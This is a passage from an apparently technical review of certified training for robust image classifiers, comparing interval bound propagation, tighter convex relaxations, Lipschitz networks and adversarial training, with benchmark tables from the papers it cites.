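Randomly initialised networks are far from this condition. Mao and colleagues prove that the expected tightness of two such layers is inversely proportional to the square root of the width between them, about 0.056 for 500 neurons, and that it falls exponentially with depth. IBP training therefore has to raise it a lot. They measured the result on CIFAR-10 with one small network and five training methods. COLT is a certified method that uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a weak extra penalty, and SABR propagates a smaller box placed around an attack. The COLT and IBP-R accuracies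 are from earlier publications.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Tightness | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

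Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, at both radii. At 2/255, COLT and IBP-R have about ten points more certified accuracy than the IBP network, with a small fraction of its tightness, because a verifier that uses better bounds than IBP can check their networks after training. At 8/255, however, the tightest networks have the most certified accuracy.

These methods differ in many ways, so the table alone can't show that tightness lowers accuracy. Mao and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they kept SABR and the radius of 2/255 and changed only the size of the propagated box. As they shrank the box from the full radius, tightness dropped sharply, and clean and certified accuracy both rose. Certified accuracy kept improving until the box was about 0.4 of the radius, by which point tightness had fallen below 0.5. They also found that tightness depends mainly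 on the size of the box and hardly on the radius the network is meant to resist. Tightness is a by-product of the bounds, and most of it is unnecessary for robustness.

The effect of network depth is another sign of the same constraint. With IBP training at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then dropped, even though a deeper network should fit its training images at least as well as a shallow one. Widening the network kept helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

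Gowal and colleagues had regarded this adaptation as the method's great strength. IBP bounds are poor on an arbitrary network, but training finds a network on which they are good. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues cut the share of test images without a certificate from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%. Mao and colleagues describe the same adaptation as a restriction that lowers clean accuracy.

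### Unstable neurons and tighter relaxations

More precise relaxations avoid the mistake in the example. They bound each neuron by linear functions of the previous layer and substitute these back until only the inputs remain. The two occurrences of $x_1$ then cancel, leaving $2x_2$ and the exact answer, 0.16.

This works because both hidden neurons are always on within the attacker's region, which makes them stable. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, is linear, so a relaxation can represent it exactly. A neuron is unstable if the lower bound $l$ on its input is negative and the upper bound $u$ is positive, so the bounds do not determine whether it is on or off. Its graph between $l$ and $u$ bends at zero, so any convex set containing the graph must also contain input-output pairs that the neuron never produces.

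With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the smallest such set is a triangle of area 0.5, while the IBP box has area 2. Wong and Kolter's convex outer adversarial polytope (COAP) effectively uses a parallelogram of area 1, bounded above and below by parallel lines. CROWN uses the same upper line and picks whichever of two lower lines gives the smaller area. Because bounding every layer this way is slow, CROWN-IBP computes the intermediate bounds with IBP and uses CROWN only for the final ones.

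A tighter shape at each neuron does not guarantee a better bound at the output. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, analyze a network with the same two hidden neurons as above, but let both inputs range from $-1$ to $1$, which makes both neurons unstable. The true range of the two neurons' sum is 0 to 2. The parallelogram relaxation gives $-1$ to 3 and IBP gives 0 to 4, so the parallelogram has the tighter upper bound and IBP has the tighter lower bound.

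Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at only about 1% for the networks and radii common in the literature. In the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which has 230,000 hidden neurons, 1% would still be 2,300 neurons, each of which loosens the bounds and adds a possible split to the verifier's search. The 1% figure is also for networks that have already been trained. If certified training removed most of their unstable neurons, doing so may have lowered their accuracy.

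### Certified and adversarial training compared

De Bartolomeis and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for a gap that robustness can't explain. They compared adversarial training, using ten attack steps, with four certified methods: COAP, IBP, CROWN-IBP and FAST-IBP, a version of IBP with a shorter training schedule. For each dataset, they used the same architecture across the methods they compared. This was a plain convolutional network for MNIST, a small residual network for CIFAR-10, and a wide residual network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The main $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ radii were 0.1 and 0.75 for MNIST, 2/255 and 36/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 and 5/255 for Tiny ImageNet. They also tested other radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

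The following table shows the error of a leading certified method minus that of adversarial training, in percentage points. A negative number means the certified network did better. The error under attack is 100% minus the attack accuracy.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified method | Extra clean error | Extra error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | FAST-IBP | 0.1 | −0.4 |
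| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | FAST-IBP | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | FAST-IBP | 1.6 | −21.7 |
| MNIST | $\ell_2$, 0.75 | COAP | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | COAP | about 17 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | FAST-IBP | about 30 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | COAP | about 24 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 72/255 | COAP | about 40 | 24.4 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 points in clean error and 20 points under attack. COAP was too expensive to run there.

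Clean error is higher for the certified network in every row. In the rows where its error under attack is also higher, the certified network is less accurate and apparently less robust, so a gain in robustness can't explain the lost accuracy. These rows are the best evidence for the second view.

MNIST in $\ell_\infty$ is the exception. FAST-IBP beat adversarial training under attack at all four radii tested, with 10.4% error against 32.1% at radius 0.4. Its clean error was still higher, by up to 1.6 points. The certified network is more robust here, so the first view could explain some or all of that small loss. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also has a negative number in the last column, but a 2.3-point gain in robustness seems a poor explanation for a 30-point loss in clean accuracy.

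De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for the conditions that widen the gap, using an artificial task as well as the images. Each example in the task is a point on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, and its label is the sphere it lies on. The margin is the distance between the spheres. If the attacker's radius is less than half the margin, a spherical boundary halfway between the spheres gives perfect clean and robust accuracy, so the first view predicts no unavoidable loss. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 500 examples, with adversarial training and with COAP, and changed one factor at a time.

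The first factor was the radius. As it grew, COAP fell further behind adversarial training in both clean and robust error, on the spheres and on CIFAR-10. It was already clear that both methods do worse at larger radii, but not that the gap between them widens.

The second was the margin between the spheres. With the radius fixed at 4, moving them closer together widened the gap to as much as 30 points in clean error and 35 in robust error. The distance between CIFAR-10 classes can't be adjusted this way, so the test is only possible on the spheres.

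The third was the shape of the set of allowed changes. The attacker could move an input only along $k$ randomly chosen perpendicular directions, by up to a fixed distance. A larger $k$ makes it more likely that one of these directions points towards the decision boundary. At a distance of 5 and a margin of 20, the gap on the spheres reached 25 points in clean error and 45 in robust error, although a perfect robust classifier exists. On CIFAR-10, the gap reached 15 points in clean error and 5 in robust error.

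In the third experiment, the worst change is easy to find exactly by searching along each line, so weak attacks can't explain the difference. But adding directions also makes the set of allowed changes larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the set's shape from the effect of its size.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that all three factors act through unstable neurons. A larger radius or a smaller margin requires a boundary that follows the data more closely, and a ReLU network builds such a boundary from more flat pieces. With more pieces, neurons switch on or off at more places near the training points, which makes more of them unstable. The relaxation then gets looser, and the enlarged set of outputs crosses the best possible boundary even where the true set doesn't. As a result, training penalizes the network for errors that no attacker could cause. Consistent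 with this account, more neurons were unstable during training when the radius was larger, the margin was smaller or there were more directions of attack.

The evidence for this last step is only correlational, as they concede, because nobody can change the number of unstable neurons in a network while holding everything else fixed. A larger radius widens the bounds on every neuron, which makes more of them unstable, but it also makes the task harder, so the number of unstable neurons and the accuracy loss could rise together without one causing the other. An earlier paper, *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, proposes a closely related hypothesis, that the loss comes from the large number of relaxed constraints combined with attacks that point in the direction separating the classes.

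The explanation also fits COAP better than IBP. COAP is exact for stable neurons, so within the network it loses precision only at unstable ones. IBP loses precision even when every neuron is stable, as in the small example at the start, and much of the pressure that Mao and colleagues describe would remain without unstable neurons.

Some methods act on unstable neurons directly. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) replaces some ReLUs with linear functions and penalises the rest according to the slope $u/(u-l)$ of the upper line. The penalty falls as a neuron moves towards being always off. With the same replacement, this penalty gave higher verified accuracy than a different stabilising penalty. This result is expected if the explanation is right, but changing the neurons also changes the function the network computes, so a controlled experiment is still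 missing.

The four certified methods all predate 2023, so the gap sizes in the table are out of date. On the small network that Mao and colleagues used at 2/255, pure IBP's clean accuracy was 18 points below PGD's, but SABR's was less than 6 points below.

### Why looser bounds often train better

If loose bounds cause the loss, tighter ones should reduce it, and for years the opposite happened. Jovanović and colleagues documented this for five relaxations. They first measured how well each one certifies an ordinary MNIST network over a range of radii, then trained networks with each and certified them at a radius of 0.3 with the same relaxation:

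| Relaxation | Tightness score on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallelogram (as in COAP) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation uses the IBP box for unstable neurons and is exact for everything else. It is provably tighter than IBP on every network, but training with it still gave worse results than training with IBP.

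On the network where IBP certifies the most images, hBox certifies all of those images and perhaps more. The best network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best network for IBP, so the relaxation itself can't be the problem. Training with hBox failed to find such a network, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to two properties of the training loss.

One is discontinuity. For example, a single neuron might have the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and $w$ is the trainable parameter. For any $w$ from $-1$ to 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 when $w$ is at most 0. Just above 0, CROWN switches to its other lower line and the bound drops to almost 0, then rises in proportion to $w$. The slope on either side doesn't reflect the jump, so gradient descent can step over it and end up in a bad region, and a large network has many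 such jumps.

The other is sensitivity, the complexity of the bound as a function of the weights. As the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN and parallelogram bounds change as ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. These high-degree functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive.

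They also tested the effect of discontinuity by varying it. They loosened IBP by widening each interval before every ReLU, then made versions that were strictly tighter but jumped as the weights changed. With a widening of 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. A version with few jumps did slightly better, at 81.8%, and the one with the most jumps fell to 57.0%, despite being tighter than the continuous version. With a widening of only 0.01, all versions were within a point of each other. This is firmer evidence than the ranking of the five relaxations, which differ in several respects at once. When they tried to repair the existing relaxations, improving one property usually damaged another, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

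Tighter bounds do train better in some settings. Jovanović and colleagues worked only with large $\ell_\infty$ radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that COAP, the tightest of their four methods, beat the others on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and was far ahead in $\ell_2$. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, its error under attack was 44.7%, compared with 68.0% for IBP and 84.9% for FAST-IBP. They measured resistance to attack, while Jovanović and colleagues measured certified accuracy, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable. The pattern still makes sense, because COAP is very tight at small radii and loosens as the radius grows, so its advantage in precision is greatest where little slack passes through unstable neurons.

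### Making tight bounds trainable

If the trouble with tight bounds is a jagged loss, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at one setting of the weights $\theta$ by its average over random settings nearby:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\eta)\big]$$

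Averaging provably makes local optima less sharp and, provided that the original loss doesn't grow too fast, makes the smoothed loss continuous and differentiable any number of times. The effect depends on the amount of smoothing, set by $\sigma$. On one small network, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5\times10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5\times10^{-4}$ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared as well.

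The average can't be computed exactly, but there are two ways to estimate it. The first method evaluates the loss at many pairs of randomly shifted weights and uses the differences to infer a direction for the update. It needs no gradients, but some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The second averages the ordinary gradients at just two shifted settings of the weights. This only doubles the computation needed for training, but the method has no guarantee when the loss has jumps.

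The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and use the less compute-intensive estimate and a branch-and-bound verifier. The relaxation that Balauca and colleagues call DeepPoly is mathematically the same as CROWN. The smaller network has about 7,000 parameters and the larger 281,000.

| Training | Smaller: clean | Smaller: certified | Larger: clean | Larger: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
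| IBP | 48.05% | 37.69% | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CROWN | 47.70% | 36.72% | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CROWN, smoothed | 54.93% | 41.14% | 67.88% | 54.91% |

On the smaller network, unsmoothed CROWN was slightly worse than IBP, consistent with the paradox. Smoothing raised CROWN's clean accuracy by 7.2 points and its certified accuracy by 4.4 points, with the same data, radius, network and relaxation. Since only the optimisation changed, the lost accuracy can't have been an unavoidable consequence of robustness. On the larger network, CROWN beat IBP by a wide margin even without smoothing, so tight bounds again did better at a small radius. Smoothed CROWN also beat MTL-IBP, which blends interval bounds with attacks, by about a point on that network.

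In the more compute-intensive, gradient-free version, smoothed CROWN had higher certified accuracy than smoothed IBP in all four settings tested with the smaller network. Smoothed CROWN did slightly better than ordinary IBP training at the small radii but worse at the large ones, with 22.19% against 25.72% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Training an even smaller MNIST network with a still tighter relaxation, which has no usable gradient, gave a slight further improvement.

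The version that needs less computation has the same weakness at large radii. At 8/255 on the larger network, smoothed CROWN reached 25.25% certified accuracy, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised smoothed CROWN's accuracy to 29.25%, barely above IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius leaves so many neurons unstable that the verifier can't finish unless training strongly restricts the network, possibly far more than robustness requires. If so, a smoother loss won't be enough, because the proof would still be too hard to complete without those restrictions.

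CROWN is also too computationally demanding for the seven-layer networks that achieve the best results, so it is unknown whether the gains persist at that size. The main comparison shows that better optimisation recovers some clean accuracy. Because it includes no adversarially trained network, it does not show what fraction of the loss due to certification is recovered.

### What the view predicts

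If the proof method causes the extra loss, the loss due to certification should shrink when the bounds get tighter or the optimisation improves, with the data, network and radius unchanged. The loss due to robustness should stay the same, because adversarial training uses no bounds. A faster verifier should also help, because it can handle networks that are harder to check, and these need less restriction during training.

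The smoothing experiments and the small-radius results fit the first of these predictions. Progress on the largest benchmarks is harder to interpret. According to Melis and colleagues, all the leading methods still rely on IBP and make it less strict by mixing in attacks. De Palma describes the loss of clean accuracy from making networks verifiable as still significant.

A fair test also has to separate the effect of better bounds from that of better tuning. Kaulen and colleagues searched the training settings of the main IBP-based methods automatically and often found settings that improved both clean and certified accuracy over the published ones. When every method got the same amount of tuning, recent progress looked much smaller, especially at larger radii. Poor settings probably caused some of the accuracy loss that earlier comparisons attributed to the proof method.

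The strongest evidence against this view would be a network trained with a tight, well-optimised and well-tuned relaxation that was still far less accurate than an adversarially trained network with the same level of robustness. The poor results at 8/255 are not yet such evidence, because the relaxation is loose at that radius and the networks were small. There are also theoretical limits on what networks certifiable by IBP can represent, but if those limits are specific to IBP, a different proof method might avoid them.

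## The view that neither loss is necessary

According to the third view, a network can be accurate, robust and easy to certify at the same time, and today's networks fall short because of how people train them. For this to be true, a classifier that is both accurate and robust on ordinary image data must exist, and some network must compute it in a form that a proof method can verify with little computation.

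### Distances between the classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, makes the case for the first claim. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Then a perfect classifier exists, and one can write it down. For each class $i$, take the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class,

$$d_i(x)=\min_{z\,\in\,\text{class } i}\|x-z\|$$

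and predict the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered input from class $y$ has $d_y=0$, and all its other distances exceed $2\varepsilon$. An attacker who moves the input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each distance by at most $\varepsilon$. Afterwards $d_y$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and every other distance is still more than $\varepsilon$, so the prediction stays correct.

Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images with different labels.

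| Dataset | Two training images | A test and a training image | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual radius after excluding a handful of bad examples. In SVHN, for instance, three of the 73,257 training images are excluded. Two are copies of the same picture with conflicting labels, and the third is very noisy.

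On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is about 27/255, more than three times the common radius of 8/255. On MNIST, the smallest distance is 0.737 and half of it is about 0.37, so no classifier can be perfectly robust on the training set at 0.4, one of the largest radii in use, which De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested.

The task that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict lacks this separation, because its noise is unbounded and its strong feature sometimes disagrees with the true label. Mangal and colleagues regard such tasks as a poor model of robustness. If two nearly identical inputs can have different true labels, it makes little sense to require a classifier to give them the same label.

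### A certificate from the margin

The second claim is easiest to see with Lipschitz certificates. A network's score function $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. In the $\ell_2$ norm, Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate as

$$\text{radius}=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{L\sqrt2}$$

where $y$ is the predicted class. The numerator is the margin, the winning score's lead over the runner-up. To close a margin of $m$ with the shortest possible move, an attacker lowers the winner by $m/2$ and raises the runner-up by $m/2$, which is a change of length $m/\sqrt2$ in the scores. Producing it takes a change of at least $m/(L\sqrt2)$ in the input.

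For example, suppose a network with $L=1$ gives three classes the scores 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5. The margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is $0.8/\sqrt2\approx0.57$. A margin of 0.20 would be enough to certify the prediction at 36/255, a common radius for CIFAR-10.

Ordinary networks have a finite $L$ too, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but usually very loose bound. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give $L\le1{,}024$, and a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of only 0.007. People therefore build 1-Lipschitz networks and train them to have large margins.

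The distance classifier fits this scheme exactly. With two classes, let its score be

$$F(x)=\tfrac12\big(d_-(x)-d_+(x)\big)$$

and predict the positive class when $F$ is above zero. Moving the input by $t$ changes each distance by at most $t$, so it changes $F$ by at most $t$. The prediction can't flip until $F$ reaches zero, which makes $|F(x)|$ a certified radius. (With a single score, the $\sqrt2$ drops out.) For an example of the positive class, $d_+=0$ and $d_->2\varepsilon$, so $F$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. The certificate covers the attacker's whole region, and certifying this classifier costs no accuracy at all.

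Leino (2023) proved a more general theorem in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*. For any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has exactly that boundary and lets the simple margin check certify every truly robust point. The natural choice is the signed distance function, whose size is the distance to the boundary and whose sign is the predicted class.

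Mangal and colleagues use this theorem to argue that accuracy, robustness and certifiability need not conflict. Certifying an arbitrary ReLU network is NP-complete, but many functions make the same predictions, and certified training can look for one that is easy to certify.

The table's distances are in $\ell_\infty$, while Leino's theorem and the formula above concern $\ell_2$, or Euclidean, distance. The Euclidean distance between two images is never smaller than their $\ell_\infty$ distance, but for CIFAR-10 this bound guarantees separation only up to a radius of 0.106, which is less than 36/255 (about 0.141). The Euclidean distances are almost certainly far larger, because two different photographs usually differ at thousands of pixel values.

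### Why 1-Lipschitz networks still lose accuracy

If the constraint is harmless in principle, the reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks for poor accuracy must have another cause. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the loss function.

Béthune and colleagues observed that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any predictions, so the constraint by itself can't lower accuracy. This rescaling doesn't enlarge the certificates either, because the margins shrink by the same factor. They also proved that 1-Lipschitz networks can reach zero error whenever the classes are separated. To demonstrate this, they trained one to reproduce a nearly fractal boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake.

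The trouble starts with the usual training loss, cross-entropy. For a label $y=\pm1$ it is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\tau F(x)}\big)$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is normally left at 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by inflating its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can't. Suppose it classifies an image correctly with a score of 0.1. The loss at $\tau=1$ is 0.644, and for an equally narrow mistake it is 0.744. Training hardly distinguishes the two cases, so it gains more from widening the margins of easy images than from correcting errors. At $\tau=100$ the losses are 0.00005 and 10, and correcting errors dominates.

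As $\tau$ approaches zero, training maximizes the average margin, counting mistakes as negative. Béthune and colleagues proved that, for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, every classifier with the best average margin has an error rate close to 50%. The accuracy loss in these cases comes entirely from the training objective.

With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network of 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, without several of the usual aids such as residual connections. This shows that some of the poor results in the literature were avoidable, but not that the trade-off goes away. When Béthune and colleagues varied the loss settings on CIFAR-10, the settings that raised clean accuracy lowered robust accuracy. Higher loss temperatures also widened the gap between training and test accuracy.

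Another obstacle, according to Leino, is that most 1-Lipschitz networks are piecewise linear, so the lines along which their score is constant are made of straight segments. The points at a fixed distance from a corner in the decision boundary form a round arc, which a piecewise-linear function can only approximate.

The score $\max(x_1,x_2)$, for example, is 1-Lipschitz, and its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. At the point $(0.8\varepsilon,\,0.8\varepsilon)$ the score is $0.8\varepsilon$, too low for a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$. The nearest boundary point is the origin, $1.13\varepsilon$ away, so the prediction is still robust at that radius. With $d$ inputs instead of two, a point can be almost $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ from such a corner and still lack a certificate.

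On a small two-dimensional dataset that two hidden neurons can classify with perfect robustness, Leino needed about 200 to certify nearly every point. Smaller networks tended to blunt the corner of their decision boundary, which made them worse classifiers as well as leaving some points uncertified. Certification could plausibly lower clean accuracy in this way even when the data don't require it, but we can't infer from a toy problem how many extra neurons a photograph classifier would need. Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a more efficient remedy than adding neurons.

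### What interval bounds can certify

The corresponding results for IBP and other relaxations seem to contradict each other, but they answer different questions.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that any continuous function on a closed, bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network for which IBP gives the function's true range on every box of inputs to within $\delta$, for any chosen tolerance $\delta>0$.

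What makes this possible is that different networks can compute the same function. Consider a function that equals 1 up to $x=0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x=1$ and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

If $x$ ranges from 0 to 2, IBP bounds the first network's output between $-1$ and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1, which is its exact range.

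Applied to the distance classifier, the theorem implies that some network classifies every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and that IBP can prove it robust on all of them at 8/255. The severe restrictions that Mao and colleagues found don't rule this out, because they apply to a given architecture, whereas the theorem allows a network of any size and design.

The proof's construction is impractically large because it builds the function from small bumps on a grid covering the input space. With only ten steps per pixel value, a grid for CIFAR-10 would have $10^{3072}$ points. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions. They also showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists, even starting from a robust network. This is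 a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether the functions needed for photographs are easier to construct.

The best-known negative result, from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), uses only three data points, at $-2$, 0 and 2 on a line, with the labels $-1$, $+1$ and $-1$. A robust classifier exists for every radius below 1, but interval bound propagation (IBP) cannot prove any one ReLU network robust at all of those radii.

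Such a network would have to switch sign exactly at $-1$ and 1, so its output would be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, IBP's bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. IBP therefore can't rule out an output of zero on some interval inside $(-1,1)$, so the proof fails before the radius reaches 1.

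They overstate this result by presenting it as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks. The theorem rules out a single network that IBP can certify all the way up to the limit, but the universal approximation theorem guarantees a network that IBP can certify up to 0.99 of the limit, and another up to 0.999. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 8/255 is less than a third of the limit.

Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart, IBP cannot certify $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more of them at radius $\alpha$ for any such network. At $\alpha=0.5$, for example, it cannot certify nine points. Yet a network with one hidden layer can be perfectly robust on any number of these points, so here the proof method does exclude good classifiers. This particular limit does not apply to deeper networks.

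### Limits of tighter relaxations

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that tighter relaxations also have limits. They asked which piecewise-linear functions can be computed by a finite network for which a relaxation gives the exact range on every box.

More precise relaxations can be exact for more functions of one variable. IBP can be exact for functions that only rise or only fall, but not for some convex functions, such as $|x|$. CROWN and the triangle relaxation, the tightest that treats each neuron separately, can also be exact for convex functions. Relaxations that bound several neurons jointly can be exact for all piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

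With two variables, even the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds for a function as simple as $\max(x,y)$. The obvious network is $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, then $x-y$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, and the triangle allows the neuron to output 0.5 when its input is 0. At $x=y=1$ this gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function gives exact bounds on every box.

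This rules out exactness, but a certificate only needs a bound on the right side of zero. The approximation theorem still applies, since a relaxation that is at least as tight as IBP on every network inherits its guarantee. Another finding in the same work may matter more in practice. In one standard way of writing a convex function of one variable with ten bends, the triangle relaxation is exact for all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ choices of the neurons' directions. CROWN with its simpler lower line fixed at zero is exact for only one. A tighter relaxation thus gives training many more acceptable networks to find, though finding them requires solving the optimization problems that Jovanović and colleagues described.

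### From existence to a trained network

None of these theorems guarantees that training will find the network it describes. The separation argument also depends on how well a dataset represents the images it was drawn from.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the whole distribution, whereas their measurements cover only a sample. The difference is serious in 3,072 dimensions. If two classes both consisted of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they would be identical and no classifier could do better than guessing. But the probability that two such images are within 0.212 of each other in $\ell_\infty$ is below $10^{-1000}$, so any dataset of them would look perfectly separated. Photographs are much more regular than noise, so the measurements are some evidence that cats and dogs in general are separated, but they can't establish it.

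In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about one altered image in ten no longer fitted its label at 8/255, which is evidence against separation. It doesn't strictly refute separation, because a camera might never produce those altered images, but it suggests that the margin at this radius is smaller than the table implies.

Yang and colleagues reply that very close images of different classes must be rare, since the test sets contained none apart from a few bad examples. They conclude that a classifier should be able to achieve both high accuracy and robustness on those test sets. Some classifier could, but the distance classifier needs to know every possible member of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a test image that is far from all training images of other classes may be even farther from those of its own.

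This doubt mostly affects the loss due to robustness. Leino's theorem, which doesn't require separated classes, implies that for any Lipschitz classifier there is another function with the same predictions whose certified accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. So in $\ell_2$, the loss due to certification is unnecessary in principle, even if the classes overlap and some loss due to robustness is unavoidable.

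Such a function can still be hard to learn from limited data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example with two classes in a plane, separated by a gap just wide enough for one perfectly robust line. Any line through the gap is accurate, but finding the robust one requires examples near the edges of the classes. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes poor robustness to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers from the available data, even where they exist.

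Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin are learnable, but their measure of how many examples this could take grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the guarantee has no practical value for images. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random labels on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, with 99.96% accuracy.

Certified training also has a problem with new images. According to Leino, training pushes a network to round off its corners only where training images need certificates. A test image near a different corner may go uncertified even if the network classifies it correctly and robustly.

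Supporters of the third view can best reply that adversarially trained networks already come close to the ideal on their training data. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation radius of 0.031, Yang and colleagues trained a network that classified 99.84% of its training images correctly, and about 93% under a ten-step attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. An ordinary network scored 100% on training images and 93.81% on test images, so almost all of the accuracy loss from adversarial training appeared only on new data.

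They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both improved, the original network can't have been at an unavoidable tradeoff between them. Clean accuracy was still below the 95.85% reached with ordinary training, and the gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller.

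This reply works less well for certified training. The deeper IBP networks that Mao and colleagues trained performed poorly even on their training images, which suggests a problem with the proof method or the optimization before generalization becomes a factor.

Mangal and colleagues concede that an ideal function can exist without being practical to learn. Their optimism is based on both theory and recent progress. Certified accuracy from Lipschitz methods on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 had risen by more than half within a few years, and the methods had begun to work on ImageNet. The second view also predicts this trend, since better proof methods should recover accuracy. Such progress would count against the first view only if a robust network, certified or not, matched the clean accuracy of an ordinary network trained on the same data.

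## How much accuracy is lost to robustness and how much to certification

The three views lead to different predictions about how much accuracy is lost to robustness and how much to certification. If robustness alone lowers accuracy, a certified network should be less accurate than an adversarially trained one only to the extent that it is more robust. If the proof method causes the extra loss, a certified network can be less accurate without being any more robust. If neither loss is necessary, both should shrink as training improves.

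### The split on one network

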